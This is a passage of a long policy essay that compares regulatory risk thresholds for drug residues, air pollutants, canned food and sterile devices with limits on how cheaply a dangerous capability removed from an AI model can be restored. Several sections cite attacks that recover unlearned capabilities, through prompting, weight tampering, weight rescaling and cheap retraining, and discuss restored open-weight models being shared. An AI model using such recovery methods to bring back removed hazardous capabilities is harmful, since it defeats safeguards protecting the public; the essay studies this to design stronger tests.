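3. It chooses a tissue to monitor and a "marker residue", a compound whose concentration tracks that of the carcinogenic residue, and works out how much of the marker would be present when the carcinogenic residue is exactly at its limit.
4. The company supplies a test with a limit of detection no higher than that amount.
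5. The drug passes if this test detects no marker when farmers use the drug as directed, including any waiting period before slaughter.

Suppose the third step gives 2 parts per billion, and some beef contains 1 part per billion of the marker. Under the 1987 definition, the beef passed whichever test the company used, because 1 is less than 2. Under the present rule, it passes if the approved test has a detection limit of 1.5 parts per billion, and fails if the limit is 0.5. The FDA now uses the tolerated risk to set the minimum sensitivity of the test, and whether the drug passes depends on the test used. A company therefore gains nothing by offering a more sensitive test than the rule requires, and may lose its approval if it does.

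Because a finding of "no residue" depends on the test used, the regulations can specify the exact test. For N-methyl-2-pyrrolidone in cattle, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows no residues detectable by a method it lists by title and date (26 September 2011).

### Kelly's critique

By the early 1990s the one-in-a-million risk level had spread far beyond animal drugs, notably to the clean-up of hazardous waste sites under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, tried to find out where the number came from. She called federal and state agencies, campaign groups, law firms and two former heads of the EPA. None of the officials who used the number knew its basis. One replied, "My mind is a complete blank," and another had assumed that someone chose it because it was such a nice phrase.

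She eventually traced it to Mantel and Bryan, who had needed some definition of "safe" in order to discuss how many animals a safety test required. When she or her colleagues asked Mantel how he had arrived at one in 100 million, he said, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Kelly makes three main charges:

- The number was arbitrary.
- It had almost no public debate, since the FDA received only two comments after asking specifically for views on it.
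- The FDA meant it as a screening level, below which a risk was "essentially zero" and needed no further attention, but other regulators came to treat it as the most risk that anyone should accept.

Her analogy for the third charge is a rule that treats a car moving at less than one mile per hour as stationary. The rule may be sensible if instruments can't measure lower speeds, but it would be absurd to make one mile per hour the speed limit on a motorway.

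Kelly was a consultant at Delta Toxicology, Inc., and presented the paper to a professional association for air pollution and waste management. Companies that pay for clean-ups have an interest in looser limits, so her claims are worth checking against the FDA's own notices.

The first charge is right about Mantel and Bryan's number, which the FDA called arbitrary in 1973, but only partly right about one in a million. The FDA gave reasons for moving away from one in 100 million, stated a criterion, and acknowledged the alternatives. Those reasons support a range of numbers and don't favor one in a million over, say, one in 300,000. Still, choosing a number from a defensible range is different from choosing one without any reason. The explanation had also been in print since 1979, even if the officials she telephoned had never seen it.

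The record contradicts Kelly on public debate, at least for the rulemaking as a whole. The 1979 notice refers to "many comments" against the 1973 level, and the National Academies also attribute the change to public comment. Kelly may have been counting only the responses to one request about one in a million, though her wording doesn't make this clear.

Her third charge matters most to anyone thinking of borrowing the number. It oversimplifies the history. One in a million was low enough to pass for de minimis, but the FDA's 1979 notice also discusses an "acceptable risk level", which the agency set partly by considering whether useful drugs could stay on the market. Kelly is still right that a number suited to one decision may be wrong for another. Refusing to approve a new cattle drug deprives its manufacturer of a product, whereas cleaning up a polluted site to the same standard can cost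 millions of dollars.

The FDA made this distinction in its own work. According to the National Academies, it considered a limit on PCBs (long-lasting industrial chemicals) in fish protective enough even though the estimated cancer risk was one in 10,000, taking into account that PCBs were everywhere and that fish is a valuable source of protein. It did not call the risk insignificant, so in the terms used earlier for AI models, it accepted a risk that it did not regard as de minimis.

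### Substances that nobody has tested

The method described so far works only for a known carcinogen that has been tested on animals. Most chemicals that seep into food from packaging have not been tested this way, and the amounts are often minute. The FDA had been deciding case by case whether a company needed to file a full petition for such a chemical, and critics found its decisions inconsistent (Rulis, 1987).

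In 1995 the agency adopted a general exemption, the threshold of regulation. A packaging chemical does not need approval as a food additive if its concentration in the diet is no more than 0.5 parts per billion. The reasoning behind it was to suppose that the untested chemical later proves to be a carcinogen, and to ask how potent it is likely to be. The FDA answered from a database of known carcinogens. For each of them the database gives the TD₅₀, the daily dose that causes cancer in half of the test animals. On a straight line down to zero,

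dose with a risk of one in a million = TD₅₀ / 500,000

Repeating this for every carcinogen gives a spread of doses. Rulis had found that the potencies of 343 carcinogens formed a bell-shaped curve. The regulator can then pick a dose low enough that most of the carcinogens would be safe.

*Low Dietary Exposure*, a guide on a packaging-law website, reports that the FDA first proposed 50 parts per trillion. At that level, a chemical that turned out to be a carcinogen would have had an 85 per cent chance of posing a risk below one in a million. The agency then chose a level ten times as high to balance caution with practicality, because companies could not have met a very low threshold for any reasonable use. If risk is proportional to dose, a carcinogen at the higher level has an 85 per cent chance of posing a risk below one in 100,000.

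A threshold of this kind sets an acceptable level of risk and, less obviously, an acceptable chance that a substance exceeds it. If about one untested chemical in ten is a carcinogen, and 15 per cent of carcinogens would exceed that level of risk, then about 1.5 per cent of all untested chemicals would. This is close to the figure in Honma (2025), *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*, that 99 per cent of chemicals would pose a lifetime risk below one in 100,000 at 1.5 micrograms a day. A person would take in that amount from 3 kilograms of food and drink containing the chemical at 0.5 parts per billion.

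Honma is describing the threshold of toxicological concern, the more general method that grew out of the FDA's exemption. Drug regulators use it for impurities that can damage DNA, and they adjust it for the length of exposure, which the FDA's food rules do not. A patient may take in 1.5 micrograms of such an impurity a day for life, 10 micrograms a day during a treatment lasting one to ten years, and 120 micrograms a day during one lasting a month or less.

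The European Food Safety Authority uses a stricter value for food. Its *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets 0.15 micrograms per person per day for substances that might damage DNA or cause cancer. In the same 3 kilograms of food and drink, this comes to 50 parts per trillion, the level the FDA first proposed and then abandoned. The values for other substances are much higher, from 18 micrograms a day for organophosphates (a family that includes many pesticides) to 1,800 for simple molecules that the body breaks down easily. Most of these values come from a database of 613 chemicals. For each structural class, toxicologists took a harmless dose lower than that of 95 per cent of the class and divided it by 100.

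More and colleagues describe the method as a tool for screening and setting priorities, which is the role Kelly thought one in a million should always have had. If exposure is below the threshold, harm is unlikely. If it is above, the substance may still be harmless, but someone has to assess it individually. The threshold does not apply where sufficient toxicity data exist or where the law requires a company to produce them.

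Some substances are too dangerous for a general threshold. The FDA's exemption excluded known carcinogens and chemicals whose structure suggests they might be carcinogens. The newer method covers many suspected carcinogens but excludes the classes whose members are often extremely potent, which drug regulators call the "cohort of concern". These classes include N-nitroso compounds, which have turned up as impurities in medicines, and substances resembling aflatoxin. The European guidance also excludes steroids, chemicals that build up in the body, and types of substance that the databases do not represent, such as proteins and nanomaterials.

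The authority revises this list as new evidence appears. It stopped excluding hydrazines, another group of suspect chemicals, after finding that only 2 of 57 would pose a cancer risk above one in a million at the threshold dose. The safety of a general exemption depends on its list of exclusions, because a rare carcinogen can be thousands of times more potent than the average one.

### Choosing the strength of a retraining test

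A developer's finding that a dangerous capability is absent depends on the test used, just as a chemist's finding of no residue does. Under a rule that a removed capability must not return to 40 per cent, for example, the RMU model that Che and colleagues attacked would have passed a test that used only prompts but failed one that tampered with its weights. If the rule does not specify the test, a developer has an incentive to choose a weak one.

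The FDA's remedy was to let the tolerated risk determine how sensitive the test must be. A regulator of AI models could work backwards in a similar way, from the number of successful recoveries it would tolerate, to the budgets of the people likely to try, to the amount of retraining that a test must include. Take the earlier example of 1,000 attackers with $10 each, 50 with $100 and two with $10,000. If the regulator would tolerate two successes a year, the removal has to withstand attackers with $100, so a test that stops at $20 is too weak to approve. If it would tolerate none, the test has to go up to $10,000. (For open weights, where people can share a restored model, the larger figure is the safer choice.)

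Under a standard that requires the capability to be "absent", a model would fail if a tester with $1 million restored it, even if nobody with that much money would ever try. Similarly, a cattle drug could fail a "no residue" rule because its manufacturer supplied a more sensitive test. A limit such as "no return to 40 per cent for less than $10,000" avoids this problem by stating what is tolerable. Testers can then use their strongest attack and report what it cost, without causing a model with a tolerable result to fail.

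Two steps of the FDA's method are much harder to carry out for AI models. The agency could calculate a dose from animal experiments, while a regulator of AI models would have to guess how many people will try to restore the removed capability and with what resources. It is also harder to establish how sensitive the test is. Chemists can check a limit of detection by adding a known amount of a drug to clean meat and seeing whether the test finds it. A tester could try something similar by running the retraining test on a model whose capability is known to be hidden rather than erased. If the test doesn't bring that capability back, then finding nothing in another model is weak evidence that its capability was erased.

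Passing that check would still not be enough, because attackers look for methods that testers have not tried, such as the rescaling of weights that Rosati and colleagues used. Residues do not adapt to tests, and the FDA may keep an approved test for years after chemists have invented a better one. A regulator that did the same with a retraining test would soon be approving models because they resisted outdated attacks.

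## How environmental regulators came to use a range instead of one limit

The FDA used a cancer risk of one in a million to judge substances that companies wanted to put into food or feed to farm animals. Agencies that regulate factories had a harder problem, because the pollution already existed and eliminating the last of it could mean closing the plants. During the 1980s, after courts had rejected simpler policies, the EPA settled on two thresholds for lifetime cancer risk. A risk above about one in 10,000 is normally too high, whatever it costs to reduce. A risk below one in a million normally needs no action. Between the two, the agency decides case by case and may consider costs.

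### The benzene decision

Benzene, a solvent also found in petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for American workplaces, cut the permitted concentration in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone showed otherwise, and to reduce exposure as far as feasible.

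The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. According to the lead opinion, OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little or no benefit, because workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that the existing one more likely than not left workers with a "significant" risk. The Court wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant.

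The Court left OSHA to decide what was significant instead of picking a number between the two, and wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket." OSHA could also lean towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. Regulators still turned the second example into a benchmark. According to the National Academies, OSHA has not regulated other workplace carcinogens below a lifetime risk of one in a thousand, although the main reason was technical feasibility.

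The two examples also use different units. One is a risk per drink, and the other is a risk from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At a risk of one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 7,800, slightly above the level the EPA later chose as its upper limit.

### The vinyl chloride ruling

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes cancer, and the EPA could not identify a harmless dose. It could forbid all emissions, which might close the industry, or require the best available control technology. In 1976 it required the technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 per cent, but did not say whether the remaining risk was safe.

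One environmental group sued and won a promise of tighter limits. When the EPA dropped the tighter limits in 1985, another group sued, arguing that the only lawful limit for such a pollutant was zero. A federal appeals court rejected both the EPA's position and the group's in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987). At the hearing, the court asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, and the EPA's lawyer answered that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth. Bork, who wrote the court's opinion, concluded that the EPA had based its decision on technological feasibility instead of health.

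The ruling split the decision into two steps:

1. The EPA decides what level is "safe", which means that the remaining risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live", not that it is zero. Only health counts at this step. If no level is acceptable, the limit has to be zero.
2. The EPA then adds the ample margin. It may set the limit lower still to allow for scientific uncertainty, and here it may consider cost and feasibility.

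Under this scheme, regulators can use cost to justify stopping at the safe level but never to justify exceeding it. Bork's "acceptable" is therefore narrower than the usual sense of a risk worth bearing for its benefits.

### Two numbers for benzene

Benzene was the first carcinogen the EPA regulated under the Clean Air Act after this ruling (Travis, 1988). The agency's 1989 policy set a number for each step. A lifetime cancer risk of about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person might be acceptable, and the margin of safety should then bring as many people as possible to a risk of one in a million or less.

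Suppose the household closest to a factory has a lifetime cancer risk of 3 in 10,000, and 2,000 people further away have a risk of 1 in 100,000. In the first step, the EPA makes the factory cut its emissions by two-thirds, whatever the cost. This lowers the risk for the 2,000 people to about 3 in a million. Eliminating their remaining risk would prevent fewer than 0.01 cases of cancer, so in the second step the EPA could reasonably decline to require another $50 million of equipment.

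The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) calls this system a "fuzzy bright line" and quotes an account in which the EPA "must eliminate" risks above one in 10,000. The National Academies describe the upper number less rigidly, reporting that the EPA has repeatedly refused to name a level of risk that may never be exceeded.

### Controls first, then a review of what remains

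Setting limits from risk estimates was slow. Between 1970 and 1990 the EPA listed eight hazardous air pollutants and finished standards for seven. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and reversed the order of work.

The EPA now starts with technology, requiring each category of large polluter to control emissions at least as well as its best performers already do. For existing plants, this minimum is the average of the top 12 per cent, or of the best five in a category with fewer than 30 plants. New plants have to match the best-controlled existing plant. The agency doesn't need a risk estimate to set these standards, and it has issued them for well over 100 categories.

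The EPA must review the residual risk within eight years of setting a standard. If the most exposed person still has a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the agency must use the 1989 approach to consider whether the public has an ample margin of safety. A plant can lawfully exceed one in a million, because that level only triggers further review. The EPA must also check at least every eight years whether control technology has improved.

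Superfund, the EPA's programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, uses the same two numbers. Its main regulation, the National Contingency Plan, treats lifetime cancer risks between one in 10,000 and one in a million as generally acceptable. Where no other legal standard settles the matter, officials start from a clean-up that would reduce the risk to one in a million, which the plan calls the "point of departure". They may then accept a higher risk within the range if they can justify it, for reasons such as cost or technical difficulty. Under the air programme, officials first make sure the risk is no higher than about one in 10,000, and then have to justify going lower. The two programmes could therefore reach different results with the same range.

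### Numbers or words in the law

Congress came close to setting a single binding limit on risk. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, report that the main House and Senate proposals of 1989 would have used a bright line, a numerical risk level written into the law, to decide how strict emission standards had to be. The final act used the number only to decide when further standards were required.

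A limit on risk can be written as a bright line, which is a number, or as a narrative standard, which uses a phrase such as "ample margin of safety" or "unreasonable risk". Legislators like bright lines because a number limits an agency's discretion. Narrative standards leave agencies very broad discretion, since the phrases are open to interpretation and courts usually defer to the agency's reading. Congress generally intended narrative standards to produce strict regulation, but they often produced little. Under the "unreasonable risk" standard of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA took only 22 actions, covering five substances, between 1976 and 1990. New York's legislature also used the word "unreasonable" in its original RAISE Act.

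Rosenthal and colleagues still doubt that a single acceptable level should apply everywhere, and they note that federal agencies had no uniform rules for calculating risk. This weakens the case for bright lines, because an agency that can choose its own method can often choose which side of the line a substance falls on. The history of the FDA's rule shows that changing the extrapolation curve could change a permitted dose by a factor of more than 30.

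### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The EPA still generally follows the 1989 approach, according to an August 2026 account by the Congressional Research Service. The current dispute is about how often the EPA may review residual risk.

Ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, is the main case. The EPA set standards for commercial sterilisers in 1994, and its 2006 review found that they gave an ample margin of safety. A 2016 assessment found the gas to be a more potent carcinogen than the agency had thought. The EPA then reviewed the standards again and issued stricter limits in April 2024. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) explains that the act requires one review, but the EPA believed it could do more. The programme's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) reports that 23 of the 88 facilities posed high lifetime cancer risks to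 people nearby, and that the EPA expected the new rule to cut emissions by 90 per cent.

In July 2025 the Trump administration gave 41 of the facilities two more years to comply. In March 2026 the EPA proposed withdrawing the 2024 risk-based limits, arguing that the best reading of the act allows only one residual-risk review (*National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, 2026). The EPA has already finished a similar rule for factories that make polyether polyols (ingredients of plastic foam). It dropped a planned second risk review and instead used its technology-based powers to set limits for ethylene oxide.

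The Environmental Protection Network's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), a summary of its comments on the sterilisers proposal, calls the EPA's reading legally flawed and says that 14 million Americans near sterilisers would face higher cancer risks. The act gives the EPA's reading some support, because it sets a single deadline for the risk review but requires the technology review to recur. The agency says technology reviews are the proper way to update a standard.

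However, another recent rule narrows that route. In February 2026 the EPA repealed some of its 2024 limits on mercury and other metals from power plants. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026), the EPA reasoned that when residual risk is low, stricter limits are "necessary" after a technology review only if they would cost industry relatively little. If both positions stand, the EPA could for decades treat a single finding of low risk, based on old evidence, as a reason not to tighten a standard.

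Fewer plants may also face a risk review. The review does not cover smaller polluters, which the EPA regulates under a looser technology standard, and in 2025 Congress repealed a rule that had kept large emitters of seven persistent pollutants under the stricter standards even after their emissions fell below the threshold. The public also has less information about the remaining risks. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports that the agency's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution, which communities had relied on for decades, are missing this year.

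### The risks that regulators left in place

Before the EPA adopted its two numbers, regulators often accepted much higher risks. Travis and a colleague found that, after regulation, the estimated lifetime risk was still above one in a million for 70 per cent of the carcinogens they examined and above one in 10,000 for 30 per cent. For zinc-oxide plants and secondary lead smelters, regulators accepted a risk of about 3 in 1,000. A 1987 review of 132 federal decisions, also led by Travis, had found that agencies tolerated higher individual risks when few people were exposed.

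The risks that remained in workplaces were even higher. The table gives the National Academies' figures for lifetime risk at OSHA's legal exposure limits, and most are far above the EPA's upper number.

| Substance | Lifetime risk per 1,000 workers | Multiple of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene dibromide | 0.2 to 6 | 2 to 60 |
| Ethylene oxide | 1 to 2 | 10 to 20 |
| Dibromochloropropane | 2 | 20 |
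| Benzene | 5 to 16 | 50 to 160 |
| Asbestos | 6.7 | 67 |
| Arsenic | 8 | 80 |
| Acrylonitrile | 39 | 390 |

OSHA called these risks acceptable but never claimed they were insignificant. One defence is that workers benefit from their jobs, and some studies have found that pay rises with risk. Another is to compare these risks with those of ordinary accidents. In 1984 the average risk of dying from work over a 45-year career was 2.9 per 1,000 in private companies with at least 11 employees, and between 7.6 and 18.6 per 1,000 in high-hazard occupations such as mining. But a worker who doesn't know about a cancer risk cannot bargain for higher pay, and the limit for acrylonitrile left a risk more than twice the top of the high-hazard range.

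The EPA answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that each law has its own purpose, so a level chosen under one is a poor guide to the level under another. That is a fair reason for treating a factory worker differently from a child who lives next door, but it does not explain the spread within a single programme, such as the nearly fortyfold gap between acrylonitrile and the lower estimate for ethylene oxide. Feasibility explains more of that spread, which means that some of OSHA's limits depended more on what employers could achieve than on how much risk workers should have to bear.

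### Risk to one person and risk to everyone

Individual risk is the chance of harm to one exposed person, and population risk is the number of harms expected across everyone exposed. The danger with the higher individual risk can have the lower population risk. If 50 people live beside a plant and each has a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, the expected total is 0.05 cancers. If 300 million people each have a risk of 1 in 2 million from something in their food, the expected total is 150. If the EPA applied its two numbers to individual risk alone, it would require action on the plant and none on the food.

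The moral purpose of a limit on individual risk is to stop an agency from disregarding the people beside the plant because there are only 50 of them. The 1989 policy partly accounts for the number of people exposed, since its second step aims to bring as many people as possible below a risk of one in a million. Travis wanted the upper limit itself to depend on the size of the exposed population, which he argued would also give different programmes an equitable common standard. Regulators had sometimes reasoned this way already. For benzene, they tolerated an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 where the expected number of cancers across the population was insignificant.

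In the vinyl chloride case, the EPA had enough information to report both measures. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. A 95 per cent cut in emissions would reduce this to at most one a year, or an average lifetime risk of about 1 in 66,000. One cancer a year sounds worse than 1 in 66,000, although both describe the same pollution. The average is also lower than the risk to people living closest to the plants.

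### Exposures that add up

A limit on each source or substance does not limit a person's total risk. Someone exposed to 150 carcinogens, each posing a risk just below one in a million, could have a combined risk of about 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the upper end of the EPA's range. Adding the risks can also give the wrong total, because some exposures modify each other's effects. Callahan and Sexton (2007), in *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, list examples such as tobacco smoke with asbestos.

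Testing every combination is impractical. An experiment on just three chemicals at five doses each would need 125 groups of animals, or 750 animals at six per group, and it would cover only one sequence of exposures. Without better data, the EPA assumes that effects add up. For substances with a harmless dose, it can calculate a hazard index:

hazard index = E₁/R₁ + E₂/R₂ + …

where E is a person's exposure to each substance and R is the exposure considered safe over a lifetime. A total of 1 or less means that harm is unlikely. Three substances at half their safe levels give 1.5, which calls for a closer look although each one passes by itself.

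In 2003 the EPA published a framework for assessing cumulative risk, which covers noise, infections and stress as well as chemicals. It only partly answers the criticism, because it describes how to organise an assessment, including parts for which no methods or data yet exist, but sets no limit on total risk. Superfund's regulation goes a little further by requiring planners to start from a risk of one in a million when several contaminants or routes of exposure make other standards insufficiently protective.

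### Numbers more exact than the evidence

In the benzene case, an industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or a risk of about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. When OSHA finally adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, the estimated risk at that limit was 5 to 16 in 1,000. This was at least ten times the witness's figure, even though the new limit was ten times stricter than the old one. The witness's estimate was for actual exposures, while the later one assumed exposure at the limit, but actual exposures under the old limit could be well above 1 part per million.

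Errors of this size matter because the ends of the range are only a factor of 100 apart. If an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is 30 times too low, the true risk is above the upper limit. Estimates can also be too high. Bork remarked that extending a straight line down from high doses gives some risk at every dose "because of the rules of arithmetic", whether or not there is any.

The courts replied that an agency can act without knowing the exact risk. The Supreme Court accepted conservative assumptions, and Bork thought the ample margin should allow for what scientists did not know. The Supreme Court also suggested that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the limit, so that the agency could keep checking its assumptions and gather evidence for tightening the limit later.

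### Applying the range to removed capabilities

Requiring controls first would suit AI models because a regulator could start without knowing how many people will try to restore a removed capability. It could require every developer to match the recovery cost that the best five achieve, much as the EPA does for small industries. But the best available method may not be good enough. The data filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment was among the most durable safeguards on record, yet undoing it took about $50 of computing. A rule that required only best practice would repeat the mistake of the EPA's lawyer, who was content with 99 parts per million.

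The regulator would therefore also have to review the risk that remains after removal. Above an upper limit, the developer could not release the model in that form, however useful the model or expensive better removal would be. Below a lower limit, the regulator would ask for nothing more. Between the two, it could weigh the expense of further removal and any loss of legitimate knowledge, such as the loss RMU caused in virology.

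The EPA's numbers would be a poor choice for these limits because they describe the risk to one person. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that kills 10 million people. In a world of 8 billion people, each person's risk over 70 years is about 1 in 1.1 million, which is too low to trigger a closer look under the Clean Air Act. Yet the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and the epidemic would be one of the worst disasters in history. The EPA looks for the most exposed person because pollution mostly harms people near its source. An epidemic could reach almost anyone, so limits for this kind of harm should apply to the risk to the whole population.

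A hundredfold gap between the limits may also be too narrow. Without any record of attacks using restored models, a risk estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000, so a model whose estimated risk is in the middle of the range could be far above it. To allow for this, the regulator could apply the upper limit to a pessimistic estimate instead of a central one.

The dispute over ethylene oxide is a reason to state in the rule itself that the regulator may repeat the review. The EPA's 2006 finding lasted ten years before new science undermined it, and a better attack for restoring a removed capability could appear within months. A later review could not undo the release of open weights, but it could still serve as the kind of backstop the Supreme Court described by showing, before the next model comes out, whether the limit was too lenient.

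## Standards for hazards that can grow back: canned food and sterile devices

Bacteria are the regulated hazard most like a removed capability because, unlike a chemical residue, they can multiply after treatment. A few survivors may be enough to make a treated product as dangerous as an untreated one. Makers of canned food and sterile medical devices both express this risk as a very small probability, which they cannot check by examining the finished product.

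### Twelve decimal reductions

*Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium common in soil, forms spores, dormant cells that can survive hours of boiling. Most people can swallow a few spores without harm. But in a sealed can of low-acid food, such as beans or fish, spores can germinate, multiply and produce the toxin that causes botulism, a paralysis that can stop a person breathing. Cans sit at room temperature for months, so *Food Safety Objective Approach for Controlling Clostridium botulinum Growth and Toxin Production* (Anderson, Larkin and colleagues, 2011) assumes that one surviving spore could make a can poisonous. Canners therefore heat the sealed cans in a retort, a large pressure cooker.

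At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the remaining spores each minute. A decimal reduction is a cut of 90 per cent, and the time it takes is the D-value. If a can starts with N spores, then after t minutes

average number of survivors = N × 10^(−t/D)

The average number of live spores per can never reaches zero. Once it is well below one, it is roughly the probability that a can contains a live spore, so an average of 0.001 means that about one can in 1,000 contains one.

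The standard data come from experiments that Esty and Meyer published in 1922. According to *100 years of thermal processing research* (Tucker, 2023), they collected 109 strains from soil, vegetables and botulism outbreaks, sealed concentrated spores in small glass containers and heated them in an oil bath. The most resistant spores took 330 minutes to kill at 100 °C, 33 minutes at 110 °C and 4 minutes at 120 °C. Each rise of 10 °C cut the time to roughly a tenth.

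Licciardello (1983), in *Botulism and Heat-Processed Seafoods*, explains how these times led to the number twelve. Esty and Meyer had started with 60 billion spores. Extending their results to 121 °C, the industry's reference temperature, gave 2.78 minutes to kill them all. In 1938 other researchers allowed for the time the samples had taken to warm up, and lowered this to 2.45 minutes. A later experiment put the D-value at 0.20 minutes, and 2.45 divided by 0.20 is about 12. With the D-value of 0.21 that many canners now use, the calculation is

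12 × 0.21 minutes = 2.52 minutes

Canners usually round this up to 3 minutes, which also gives twelve reductions at the higher D-value of 0.25.

The figure of twelve reductions originally came from how many spores two scientists had in their samples in 1922, not from a judgment of how much risk the public should bear. U.S. rules require "commercial sterility", which means that the food contains no microbes able to grow in it under normal storage and no live ones that endanger health. The industry settled on twelve reductions as its way of meeting that requirement. Anderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, call it a "common misconception" that the agency itself requires twelve.

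### A probability that nobody has observed

Twelve tenfold reductions cut the number of spores by a factor of a trillion, but the chance that a can is dangerous also depends on how many spores it held at the start. A can that started with 1,000 spores, a figure Anderson and colleagues cite as a conservative estimate, has a one in a billion chance of containing a surviving spore. If it started with a billion spores, the chance is one in 1,000.

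Researchers can't confirm the smaller figure by looking for survivors, because there would be too few to find. The United States produces about 10 billion packages of low-acid canned food a year. If every package started with 1,000 spores, only about ten would contain a live spore after treatment. Researchers instead count survivors after milder treatments, which leave enough to count, and assume that the same rate of killing continues.

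The chance that a spore survives is very sensitive to that rate. For a can with 1,000 spores and 2.52 minutes of heating, a D-value of 0.25 minutes instead of 0.21 raises the chance from one in a billion to about one in 12 million. Tucker also cites a 1988 experiment on one strain that found a D-value of about 0.13, which would make the chance less than one in 10 quadrillion. A regulator who wrote any of these figures into a rule would be claiming far more precision than the experiments provide.

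Canned food has an excellent safety record, but the record does not show which figure is right. Licciardello reports that of 775 billion cans sold between 1926 and 1971, three caused fatal botulism, or about one in 260 billion. But many of those cans never contained spores. Canners also commonly heat food for about twice as long as preventing botulism requires, to kill tougher bacteria that spoil food but don't poison people. Boiling the food before a meal also destroys the toxin. Anderson and colleagues know of no outbreak caused by properly processed food, and conclude that they cannot calculate the true risk of such food.

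The tougher bacteria can also reveal that a can was underheated. Tucker notes that some are more than five times as resistant to heat as *C. botulinum*, so they are likely to survive and spoil the food when a retort doesn't heat it enough. If a can is swollen or smells foul, the dangerous spores may have survived too.

### One in a million for medical devices

Canners aim for a fixed reduction in microbes, whereas manufacturers of syringes, implants and surgical instruments use a similar calculation to limit the probability that any survive on an item. Under the European standard EN 556-1, *Sterilization of medical devices* (2024), a manufacturer that sterilises a device in its final packaging may label it "STERILE" only if the probability that it carries a live microbe is no more than one in a million. This probability, called the sterility assurance level, applies to each item, so a batch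 of 10 million syringes that just met the standard could include about ten with a live microbe.

The standard defines "sterile" as free of live microbes, but explains that nobody can guarantee this for any one item because sterilization reduces the number of live microbes roughly exponentially, so some chance of survival always remains. Inspecting the product cannot verify how small that chance is. A manufacturer complies by keeping records showing that the devices went through a validated process, one it has tested in advance and continues to monitor.

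Von Woedtke and Kramer, in *The limits of sterility assurance*, describe a common way to validate a sterilization process. The manufacturer puts a million highly resistant but harmless spores on each of several test objects and runs half of the intended treatment. If no spores survive, the manufacturer credits the half treatment with six tenfold reductions and the full treatment with twelve. Starting from a million spores per item, twelve reductions would leave an average of one spore per million items. Real devices usually carry fewer and weaker microbes than the test objects, which adds a margin of safety. The method still depends on how many objects the manufacturer tests, because testing more objects makes it more likely that a rare survivor will be found.

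Von Woedtke and Kramer could measure survival down to about one spore per hundred objects. Reaching one per million takes four more tenfold reductions, which no experiment can measure, so the manufacturer has to assume that microbes go on dying at the same rate. In their own experiments with treatments other than heat, the rate was never constant. Most spores died quickly and the rest survived much longer. They cite a similar result for radiation, in which one dose killed 99.9 per cent of the microbes and killing the last 0.1 per cent took a dose at least five times as strong. Extrapolating from the fast early phase would give a treatment that is much too short. They conclude that nobody can guarantee the one-in-a-million level for methods other than heat.

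Heat kills spores at a more regular rate, though not a perfectly regular one. When Licciardello heated spores of type E, a less resistant kind of *C. botulinum* found in fish, a small fraction survived longer than the rest. He calculated his D-values from only the first three or four reductions.

### The case for weaker levels

Von Woedtke and Kramer write that the one in a million level is "neither evidence based" nor possible to confirm by experiment. They also argue that it is stricter than patients need, because unwrapped surgical instruments can pick up new bacteria from the air of an operating theatre, and a wound infection usually takes far more than one microbe. They say it is practically impossible to find a difference in infection rates between products sterilised to one in a million and to one in 1,000. This does not show that no difference exists, since one that small would be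 hard to detect. The stricter level also costs more, uses more energy and can damage delicate products.

They propose levels that depend on the product:

| Product | Proposed chance of a live microbe per item |
|---|---|
| Medicines that tolerate heat | 1 in a million |
| Medical devices that tolerate heat | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reusable devices that do not tolerate heat | 1 in 1,000, if validated cleaning first removes more than 99.99 per cent of microbes |
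| Other products meant to be sterile | No fixed figure; the manufacturer proves the greatest effect that experiments can measure |

Regrowth is one reason to keep the strict level for some medicines. Von Woedtke and Kramer want regulators to consider whether microbes could multiply during storage, and they find one in a million reasonable for water-based injections. By the same reasoning, a removed capability needs a stricter limit in an open-weight model, where one person can restore it and share it, than in a model that a company can withdraw.

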